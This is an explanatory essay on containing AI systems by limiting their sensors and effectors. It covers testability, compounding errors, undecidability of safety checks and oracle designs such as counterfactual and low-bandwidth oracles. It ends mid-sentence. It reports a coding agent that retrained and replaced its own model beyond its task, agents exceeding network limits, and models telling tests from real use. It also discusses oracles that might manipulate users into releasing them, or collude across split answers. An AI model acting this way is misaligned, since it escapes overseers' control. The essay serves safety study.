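# Containing an AI by limiting its senses and actions, and the comparison with raising an infant

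## Sensors, effectors and what it means to contain an AI system

Containment is an approach to AI safety that limits what a system can reach, so that it can do little harm whatever its inclinations. A developer might keep a program off the internet, show it only certain files, or allow it only to print text. Security engineers have long handled untrusted software in much the same way. Containment has become more pressing with AI because companies now sell systems that browse the web, run commands and work for hours with little supervision, and someone had to decide to give them each of those abilities.

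### The cycle of sensing, choosing and acting

Any machine that responds to its surroundings repeatedly takes in information and selects an output, which then has some effect. A *sensor* is any channel through which the information comes in, such as a camera, a typed question or a web page. An *effector* (engineers also say *actuator*) is any channel through which the system changes something outside itself, such as a motor, a software command or a text that someone reads. Text is easy to overlook as an effector because it acts through its readers, who may believe it and, for example, wire money to a stranger.

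A thermostat has one sensor, a thermometer, and one effector, a switch on the boiler. It turns the boiler on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when the room passes 21. The boiler warms the room, which changes the thermometer's next reading. This is a *closed loop*, because the system's outputs change the world in ways that affect its later inputs. A boiler on a timer, which burns from six until eight whatever the weather, runs in an *open loop*, because its only input is the time, which its heat doesn't affect.

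A chess program can run in an open loop or a closed one. If someone pastes in positions from old tournament games and asks for the best move in each, the loop is open, because the program's answer has no effect on which position comes next. In a live game the loop is closed. The program's move changes the board, the opponent replies, and the program then faces a position it helped create, so a blunder at move ten still affects the position at move thirty. The code that evaluates positions is the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the program's output affects its later input. Whether a loop is open or closed therefore has little to do with how clever the system is. A thermostat is a very simple machine that runs in a closed loop, while a chess program that plays better than any human runs in an open loop when it works through old positions.

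An *agent* is a system that chooses a series of actions in a closed loop to complete a task. The chess program barely qualifies, though people who sell "AI agents" mean something with many more effectors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents by their perception, planning, memory and execution. Perception and execution are other names for sensing and acting, and planning is a demanding kind of choosing. Memory is an addition to these, since a simple thermostat responds to the current temperature without keeping a record of earlier ones.

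### How a language model comes to behave as it does

Most of today's agents have a language model at their centre, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a *weight*. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. Training has two main stages.

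In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict a vast body of text. Developers first cut the text into tokens, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes as short chunks often just a few characters long. The network guesses the next token. An algorithm then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. UT Austin's lecture slides *How models are made* call this "blame assignment", repeated for trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly and has picked up a great deal of grammar, fact and computer code, but it is not yet a very useful assistant.

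Post-training turns it into one. Developers show the model examples of good answers and then apply *reinforcement learning*, training in which actions that earn reward become more likely. The reward can be based on human judgment. Raters rank several answers to the same question, a separate model learns to imitate their rankings, and its scores serve as the reward. The reward can also come from a program that checks whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. UT Austin recounts a 2022 comparison in which human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion weights and post-training on human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and only pretraining. Post-training had changed what the smaller model tended to do with its capabilities, but the raters were judging helpfulness on one set of prompts, so it need not have been more capable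 in general.

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Its *context* consists of whatever the user types and any documents or search results that the software adds. The context affects the output on that occasion but doesn't change the weights. UT Austin says that prompts and tools change what the model does but "never what it knows". This is true of the weights but slightly misleading about the whole system, since a model with a web page in its context can use facts that its weights never held. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives a practical reason for not updating the weights continually, which is that doing so is costly and complicated. Without other aids, a model that has solved a hard problem therefore has to start from scratch if it gets the same problem the next day.

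Developers get around this by letting the system keep notes. *Learning on the Job* (The Memory Company, 2026) gave models with fixed weights an external store of plain-language rules, which the system distilled from its own past attempts and the feedback on them. The success rates of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 rose as the store filled, but stayed flat without it. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the notes an agent retrieves change its actions, and its actions determine what experience is available for the next round of notes. Anyone who wants to predict what such a system will do has to examine its notes, which may change from week to week, as well as its weights.

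Fixed weights are an industry convention, and there are exceptions. In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor described how it retrains a model on its users' interactions, producing a new version every five hours. Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, went further and let a model with 27 billion weights edit itself. The model was given its weights and its own graded answers to mathematics problems. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, the edit raised the model's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen.

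### Access and containment

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software called *scaffolding*. When the model writes a command in a certain format (such as the name of a tool and what to do with it), the scaffolding carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat window, filters, web access and connections to other applications. A system's sensors and effectors are therefore mostly outside the model, so a developer can quickly add or remove one without changing the model's weights.

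*Access* means everything a system can reach, including its sensors and effectors, stored data, computing power and other agents. People who grant access do not always see how much they are granting. In experiments reported in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, a coding agent received a routine software-maintenance task. The agent retrained and replaced the language model that powered both the application and future instances of the agent itself. Nobody had told it to train anything, but it could reach the weights, the training tools and a way to install the result, so its access included the means to change its own future behaviour.

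*Containment* means keeping a system safe by limiting its access, whatever the system may be inclined to do. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a narrower use, a container in which researchers could safely test a system they did not yet understand. The most common tool is the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment in which a system's commands run without reaching anything outside. An agent can write files there, delete them or crash the whole machine, and the damage stays in a copy that its developers can throw away.

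### Two routes to safety

Besides limiting what a system can do, people can try to shape what it is inclined to do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the limits "capability control" and the shaping "motivation selection". *AI Safety* (2026) similarly separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from failures in the permissions, software and oversight around it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to use both approaches. Developers first try to train a model that does not pursue unintended goals. In case that fails, they also restrict its access and monitor it, much as a company's security team would treat an untrusted insider.

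Good inclinations would be enough if developers could reliably instil and confirm them, but at present they can do neither. Askell and Carlsmith concede in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its models to have, that training methods remain "imperfect and imprecise" and that a model may have flawed values without being aware of it. Confirming good inclinations is even harder than instilling them. Testers most need to know how a system behaves when it has a real chance to do serious harm, but giving it that chance means risking the harm. A staged chance is safer, but it is informative only if the system cannot tell it from a real one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from actual use.

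An AI system can also cause harm by mistake. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power outage. The agent may have had exactly the goals its developers intended. A cap on the load it could send down any one line might still have prevented the outage.

Limits are attractive because they work without anyone having to understand what goes on inside the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each agent the fewest tools that its role requires, because an agent that cannot call outside services cannot leak data by calling them. This reasoning is close to a tautology, which makes it dependable but also means it covers little, since the data may leak in some other way.

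A deeper difficulty is that a system has to affect something to be worth running. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, makes this point in its summary of "boxing", his term for cutting an AI off from the world. Any channel left open for useful work can also be used for harm. An assistant with permission to send email can send a true message or a false one, and the mail server will deliver either. What the system does within its permitted channels depends mostly on its inclinations and on whoever is watching.

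Limits can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes agents that were given network access only to download software packages but used it to make arbitrary internet requests. The paper attributes this to poor engineering of the boundary and doesn't conclude that boundaries cannot work, which seems right. Still, a system inclined to look for gaps will presumably find more of them, so a developer who neglects the system's inclinations will need a much stronger boundary. Even limits that work have drawbacks. Askell and Carlsmith admit that if a model's values are in fact trustworthy, Anthropic may be imposing restrictions that it would regret if it could verify that they are.

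### An assistant on a sealed computer

A small biology laboratory might install an AI assistant on a sealed computer with a keyboard and a screen but no network connection or camera. If a researcher types that last night's samples have spoiled and asks why, the assistant has only its weights and that description to go on. It might suggest that the freezer's temperature setting is too high. Researchers call such a system an *oracle* because it is only permitted to answer questions. It cannot adjust the freezer itself, so a wrong answer affects the freezer only if someone believes it and acts on it.

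Some months later, the laboratory lets the assistant read the web. It can now look up the freezer's manual, along with anything else online, true or false. Next, the laboratory lets it run commands online, so it can change the freezer's setting through the control software instead of only recommending a change. The temperature it reads an hour later is then partly a result of its own actions. Finally, the laboratory attaches a robot arm. With it, the assistant can move the trays somewhere colder, but it could also drop them.

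| Stage | What the assistant can sense | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed computer | Typed questions | Text on one screen |
| Reading the web | Web pages as well | The same text, plus the requests it sends for pages |
| Running commands online | The results of its commands as well | Files, accounts and any machine it can log in to |
| Moving a robot arm | A camera image and the arm's position as well | Objects within the arm's reach |

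Suppose the model's weights are the same in every row of the table. With the arm attached, the model still has whatever inclinations it had on the sealed computer, including any it had no chance to show there.

The assistant's development is a little like a child's. Alan Turing, the mathematician, made a similar comparison in 1950 when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The comparison can be used to claim that a machine, like an infant, starts out weak and ignorant and becomes capable by sensing and acting. It can also be used to claim that a machine with a good upbringing would have good values, but this could be false even if the claim about learning were true.

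## Why fewer inputs and outputs make behaviour easier to predict

Each channel the laboratory gives its assistant multiplies the number of things that could happen. As channels are added, the share of cases that someone can test in advance falls from nearly all to a small fraction. This is the main reason to think that limiting access makes behaviour easier to predict, though it holds less generally than it first appears to.

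### Counting the cases

Suppose a program accepts only the 1,000 questions on a fixed list and answers each with yes or no. Its code doesn't change, it keeps no memory of earlier questions and it uses no randomness. A tester who doesn't understand how the program works can still ask all 1,000 questions and write down the answers, and the resulting list completely describes what the program will do.

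The narrow output also lets the laboratory assess the consequences of a wrong answer without testing the program. If the answer controls a freezer alarm, the alarm either rings or stays silent, and the laboratory can work out beforehand whether it could tolerate a false alarm or a missed one. The same reasoning would apply to a program that accepted a billion questions, or to one that somebody had tampered with.

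If an agent can perform 20 different actions and receive 20 different observations, a step consisting of one action and one observation can go in 20 × 20 = 400 ways. There are 160,000 possible histories after two steps, and 400^10, or about 10^26, after ten. A tester who checked a billion histories a second would need over three billion years to check all the ten-step histories.

This count is too high for an agent that always does the same thing after the same observations. The tester then only has to vary the observations, which gives 20^10, or about 10^13, sequences, and the same tester would get through those in under three hours. By the twentieth step, however, the observations alone bring the count back to about 10^26. Language models also usually choose each token partly at random, so the same observations can lead to different actions.

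Removing channels reduces the number of possible histories just as quickly. With two actions and two observations per step, ten steps allow only about a million histories. Stopping the original agent after two steps allows even fewer, so a developer who limits the length of a task may gain as much predictability as one who removes most of the tools.

Real systems accept far more inputs than the program with 1,000 questions. A text box that takes 100 characters, each a letter or a space, accepts about 10^143 different messages, so even the assistant on the sealed computer cannot be tested in full. A large number of inputs is less of a problem when the designers know the rule a system follows. A pocket calculator that multiplies ten-digit numbers has about 10^20 possible inputs, but its designers don't need to test them all because they know the rule it uses. The developers of a neural network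 mostly have no such rule, so they have to test a sample of cases and hope that the rest are similar.

Even a very simple program may behave differently in the cases that weren't tested. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that computes the square numbers in order and performs a forbidden operation as soon as it reaches a square of at least a million. It follows the rule for 1,000 steps and breaks it at step 1,001, so a tester who stopped after 1,000 steps would have had no warning.

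### How errors add up over many steps

A longer task also gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. To complete it nine times in ten, the agent would need an error rate of about one in a thousand steps.

That calculation treats the steps as separate events, but in a closed loop an error also changes what the system faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can worsen performance in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's choices from recorded examples. One of their test cases was steering a kart in a racing video game. A good driver seldom leaves the middle of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of returning to it. A learner that drifts to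 the edge is in a situation unlike those it trained on (researchers call this *distribution shift*) and is likely to make another error there.

Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations the expert encounters, and T the number of steps. If the learner's choices didn't affect later situations, it would make Tε errors on average. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 0.1, or one error in every ten runs. If its choices do affect later situations, one error can lead to errors at every later step. An error is about equally likely at each step, so on average half the run remains after it, which gives roughly T²ε/2 errors, or about 5.

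The theorem's upper bound is T²ε, which here is 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that on some problems the number of errors does grow with the square of T. They quote a formula for one such problem, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. With the same error rate and length, the formula gives about 4.7 errors. So the same learner can make about fifty times as many errors once its outputs affect its inputs.

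Whether it does depends largely on whether errors can be repaired. Ross and colleagues write u for the extra cost of one wrong choice if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra cost is at most uTε, and u is small when the expert could steer back to the middle of the track in a few steps. With u equal to 3, the limit would be 0.3 in the example. For this limit to hold, ε has to be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Their training method, DAgger, aims to reduce that rate. The learner drives, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat the process.

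*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that a learner can keep its errors from growing with the square of T, the number of steps, if it knows how its environment responds to each action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially when the actions are quantities such as a steering angle instead of choices from a fixed list. Its proof uses control problems designed to be hard, in which the damage from a small error can grow by a factor of at least 17/16 per step until it reaches a cap. If the cap is high enough, the damage can grow several hundredfold over 100 steps.

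### Predicting actions and predicting results

Adding a sensor to form a closed loop can make a system's actions harder to predict but the outcome easier to predict, and people often care more about the outcome. Nobody could list in advance the minutes at which a thermostat will switch the boiler on during a January night, because they depend on the wind and on who leaves a window open, but the room will still be at about 20 degrees in the morning. If the boiler runs on a timer instead, anyone can say exactly when it will burn, but not how warm the room will get.

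This is an exception to the rule that fewer inputs are better, but it holds only if the boiler is powerful enough and the thermometer measures the right thing. A thermostat next to a hot lamp will reliably keep the room too cold. Knowing the result in advance is also reassuring only if the effectors can't do serious harm along the way. A thermostat's unpredictable actions are harmless because it can only turn a boiler on or off, but an agent with twenty actions might deliver the result its user asked for just as dependably and delete somebody's files in the process.

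Agents built on language models are predictable, like the thermostat, up to a point. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each model ten times on each task. The tools were simulations that always returned the same reply to the same command, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical in every run, the order in which agents used their tools scored 0.87. The details they entered into the tools, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69, and their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

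Variation in details, some as trivial as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, had no detectable connection with failure. But agents completed the task correctly in 90.2% of runs where their choice and order of tools were most consistent, against 61.2% where they were least consistent. Vague requests also made agents less consistent, and Yagubyan found that vagueness affected the details more than the choice of model did. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which newer models have since superseded.

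### What happens to agents on longer tasks

The figure of 0.37 for a hundred steps depends on errors being independent, which they usually aren't. If 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 99% never do, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but 99% of runs succeed. Real failures also cluster, though seldom so neatly. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o, a model now long superseded, completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. Presumably some of the tasks were easy for it and others nearly hopeless.

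Errors can also become more likely as a run goes on, which makes the simple calculation too optimistic. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine models follow a chain in which each link could be found only by inspecting the one before. The table gives the success rates of four of them. The last column is the square of the eight-step success rate, which is the rate expected at sixteen steps if errors are independent and occur at a constant rate.

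| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The three larger models did much worse at sixteen steps than expected from their results at eight. Across the long runs in the study, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and an agent that had gone wrong rarely recovered. The samples are small, though. Every success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about fifteen runs, and one small model did better at sixteen steps than at four. Mittal's projected success rates for other benchmarks are best ignored, because the average accuracy of 0.61 per step would give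 about 2% after eight steps, not the 42% in the paper. Newer models have superseded all four in the table.

The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Khanal and colleagues tested ten openly released models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes and the longest two hours or more. On software tasks, the average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The strongest models lapsed into disorganised tool use more often than the others, in up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to the models' more ambitious plans. Adding a memory of earlier steps didn't improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, so an extra input doesn't necessarily make an agent more dependable.

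Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested newer models, versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, in over 3,100 runs. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's own missteps didn't make the task count as harder. Success again fell as tasks grew longer, but the length at which it fell varied widely by type of task. Agents that moved objects in a simulation could fail after only a few actions, while agents on the web coped well with a similar number. On longer tasks, a larger share of the failures came from bad plans and from forgetting earlier instructions.

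Testers could plan around an agent that always failed in the same way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models fail. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into a consistent part, where the model tended towards the same wrong answer, and a random part, where its answers varied. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share became. This held even between shorter and longer attempts at the same coding task. Bigger models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Since the measure is a share, a model can make fewer errors overall and still be harder to predict when it does err. A trial run is therefore less informative about a long task than about a short one. Combining several attempts reduced the randomness, but this is harder to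 do with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, than with answers.

Newer models have since replaced the GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, as well as those that Hägele and colleagues used (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family). Current models finish far longer tasks, so the task length at which success collapses has certainly increased. These measurements cannot show whether the decline has the same shape at longer task lengths.

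### Checking a program by reading it

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether its code would ever do harm. Such a checker would let testers avoid running the cases, so the number of histories would no longer matter.

Their proof builds on Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Now suppose a perfect harm-checker exists. For any program, someone could then write a new one that first runs the old program in isolation and, if that finishes, performs a harmful action. The new program does harm exactly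 when the old one finishes. Checking the new program for harm would therefore determine whether the old one finishes, and since Turing showed that no program can do this for every program, there can be no perfect harm-checker.

To get from that result to the paper's title, Alfonseca and colleagues have to assume that a superintelligence can run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. The last assumption is important for containment, because if a program has no effector that could do harm, checking whether it will do harm is trivial, and the answer is always no. The theorem limits what we can determine from a program's code, but it doesn't rule out removing effectors. That approach is least useful for a system that writes text for people, since nobody can list all the harmful sentences and remove them.

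*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers don't need to check every possible program, only the one they are about to run, which they can write so that it is easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. The objection is right about the theorem that no procedure can check every program. But it is less reassuring about today's agents, which run on trained networks that no engineer wrote line by line, and which often write and run new programs of their own. CSER concedes that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice even where no theorem rules out predicting it.

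Another reply is that real computers are finite. A machine with m bits of memory can be in only 2^m different states, so a program without outside input that has done no harm after 2^m steps must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same harmless steps forever. In principle, a tester can wait for this to happen, but with only 300 bits, less than a short sentence of text takes up, the wait is already about 10^90 steps. Pérez-Acle proves that there is no general shortcut. Even if every program has a time limit, any checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as running them to the limit, so in the worst case the laboratory could learn as much in the same time by watching the program run in a sandbox. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

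Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, want developers to build the limit in by using designs that guarantee a system always stops. This makes checking possible but does not make the system safe, because it can do harm before it stops. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds that a check on one finite system covers only that system. If the system modifies itself, as Irregular's coding agent did when it replaced its own model, the check no longer applies, and no single procedure can cover every system it might become.

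Restricting what programs may contain works better. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) is very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, but he accepts that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. Pérez-Acle cites a more useful example, eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that a superintelligence confined to such programs couldn't help with epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but their objection is about lost usefulness, which will vary a great deal from one job to another.

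The eBPF verifier also shows that a checker can refuse any program it cannot prove safe. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but not one that approves only safe programs and rejects some safe ones too. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but the conjecture was still unproved when the paper appeared. A cautious checker might therefore reject the program, and a laboratory would lose nothing by not running it.

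As programs become more complicated, cautious rules refuse a larger share of the safe ones. The simplest such rule admits only programs that contain no forbidden operation, even in a part that would never run. Pérez-Acle found that this rule admitted 71.9% of all possible safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A better rule would admit more, but any rule that never approves an unsafe program will also refuse some safe ones.

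Most programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million programs at random, and 1.6% of them performed the forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, watching the first eight steps missed almost a third of those that performed it, but watching 128 steps caught them all. Programs that behave well through a long test and badly afterwards are rare unless somebody writes them deliberately. A capable AI system could write them, so how much a gatekeeper can rely on tests depends partly on what that system is inclined to do.

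## Systems that can only answer questions

An oracle, like the assistant on the laboratory's sealed computer, is about as contained as a system can be while remaining useful. Its answers are still effectors, because people act on them. A researcher who reads that the freezer should be colder can refuse to turn the dial, but this safeguard works only against answers the researcher can recognise as bad.

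### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such a forecast may make itself either false or true. Sometimes the aim is to make the forecast false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it.

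A forecaster who knows how people will react to a prediction can allow for their reaction. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces this idea to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that a public prediction can come true even though people respond to it. But there may be several such predictions. Suppose depositors will empty their accounts if a trusted oracle says that their bank will fail, and will leave their money alone if it says that the bank will survive. Whichever forecast the oracle gives will come true. An oracle scored on accuracy does equally well with both, so the scoring doesn't determine whether the bank fails. If the oracle also has to forecast the bank's share price, it can score better by predicting failure, because a failed bank's shares are worth nothing, which is easy to predict.

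### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs meant to be safe even if the oracle is far more intelligent than its users. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle that maximises reward would then give that answer to any question.

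Their *counterfactual oracle* gains nothing by doing so. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces a number. Chance then determines what happens to the number. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone for good, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic checker then waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The reward is

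R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the real figure and S is the score for accuracy. I_E equals 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that talked people into opening the box would earn nothing, because people only ever read answers whose reward is already fixed at zero.

The score has to be a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting the average value it expects. A simple one is −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error. If the oracle's information makes profits of 10 and 20 equally likely, answering 15 always scores −25, while answering 10 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −50. Any answer other than 15 lowers the expected score, so the oracle does best by answering honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar case in which a football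 referee earns a reward for every decision that an infallible video review confirms. The referee's best policy is to call what he believes happened.

Nobody sees an erased answer, so it can't influence the figure that the checker compares it with, and the oracle isn't rewarded for self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, profits ran from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If the prediction became public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If the oracle publicly predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

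The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero during training, but its error on published ones did not. Under the formula, once the network has learned the hidden figures, every profit comes out 30% above its prediction when that prediction is published. The average squared error therefore stays at about 19 however long the training continues. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would have been exactly right, and publishing it would have raised the company's profit by three quarters.

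For many purposes, the counterfactual answer is more useful. If the oracle predicts that the freezer will fail on Thursday, it is predicting what would happen if nobody were warned, so the laboratory can move its samples on Wednesday. An oracle scored on published answers would be wrong if it gave that warning.

The design restricts what people can ask. The checker must measure the result automatically, in a way that nobody can manipulate. A hospital that asks whether a treatment will work must be ready to test the treatment even when an erasure hides the answer. Users also mustn't ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. The original oracle might anticipate this and predict what happens once people have read the other oracle's answer, so published answers would again affect the result. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds a counterfactual oracle differently,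 by having the system use a model of a world that its designers have deliberately made different from the real one.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses its answer from a fixed list, and its designers have removed any answer that might lead to its release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the oracle could earn 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst and something in between for the rest. The reward must cover only the current question, because otherwise the oracle could gain by giving a series of answers that are harmless one at a time but dangerous together.

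Because people read these answers, self-fulfilling predictions are a problem again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers. Suppose the oracle is asked which company's shares will gain the most in a week, and its tip adds 5 percentage points to the gain. Company A's shares would gain 10% without a tip. If company B's shares would gain 3% without one, a tip would raise that only to 8%, so A is still the best answer. If B's shares would gain 7%, a tip would raise that to 12%, which is more than A's 10%. The oracle could then name either company and be right, because its tip would determine which one gained more.

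Short answers can also become unsafe when people combine them. Suppose the designers are confident that no 5-bit message can do harm, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is one of 2^5 = 32 messages believed safe, but together they form one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 longer messages, which nobody has shown to be safe. If people can't tell whether one half is right until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both oracles released. The arrangement is safe only if people can check the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they ask the other.

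The number of bits in an answer is at best a rough guide to its danger. A one-bit "yes" to the question of whether a vaccine is safe for children could affect millions of people. The design works best in cases like the freezer alarm, where the laboratory can judge the consequences of every answer in advance.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke start with a system that may already have goals and arrange its rewards so that it can't advance them through its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system that is unlikely to acquire goals at all. The design, called the Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The predictor's training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability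 that follows from fixed data and fixed starting assumptions, called the prior.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, and Bengio and colleagues suspect that the models pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. The Scientist AI's training data therefore includes a source for every claim. In an example from *AI Safety*, a company says its product is safe. The data records only that the company said so on a certain date, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

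The central condition is *consequence-invariant training*, which means that nothing in the training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning aimed at future outcomes. It also rules out some practices that seem sound, such as publishing forecasts from several versions of a predictor and keeping the most accurate one, because a version that caused a bank run by forecasting one would score well. Developers may choose between versions only by their performance on the fixed data. They can add later events to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary records.

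The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating the publication of an answer as another event in the world and estimating what would follow. If several forecasts would come true once published, ordinary software around the predictor chooses among them using written rules that people can inspect, for example by releasing the one with the lowest estimated risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes a different remedy, in which the oracle returns a set of values instead of a single number and treats all the self-fulfilling ones equally.

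Bengio and colleagues also state the condition mathematically. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, training must treat a predictor the same way as its counterpart with those futures swapped throughout. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that the published forecast can influence. Up and down are mirror images, so a predictor with this symmetry that pulls the number towards +5 on one side must pull it equally hard towards −5 on the other. It therefore can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to 0, the only point that stays the same when up and down are swapped, so the protection is incomplete even in this simple example.

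### What the safety bound proves

In the full design, the surrounding software also acts as a guardrail. It withholds any answer that would, by the predictor's own estimate, raise the odds of a specified harm too much. This fails if the predictor underestimates the harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They then prove that

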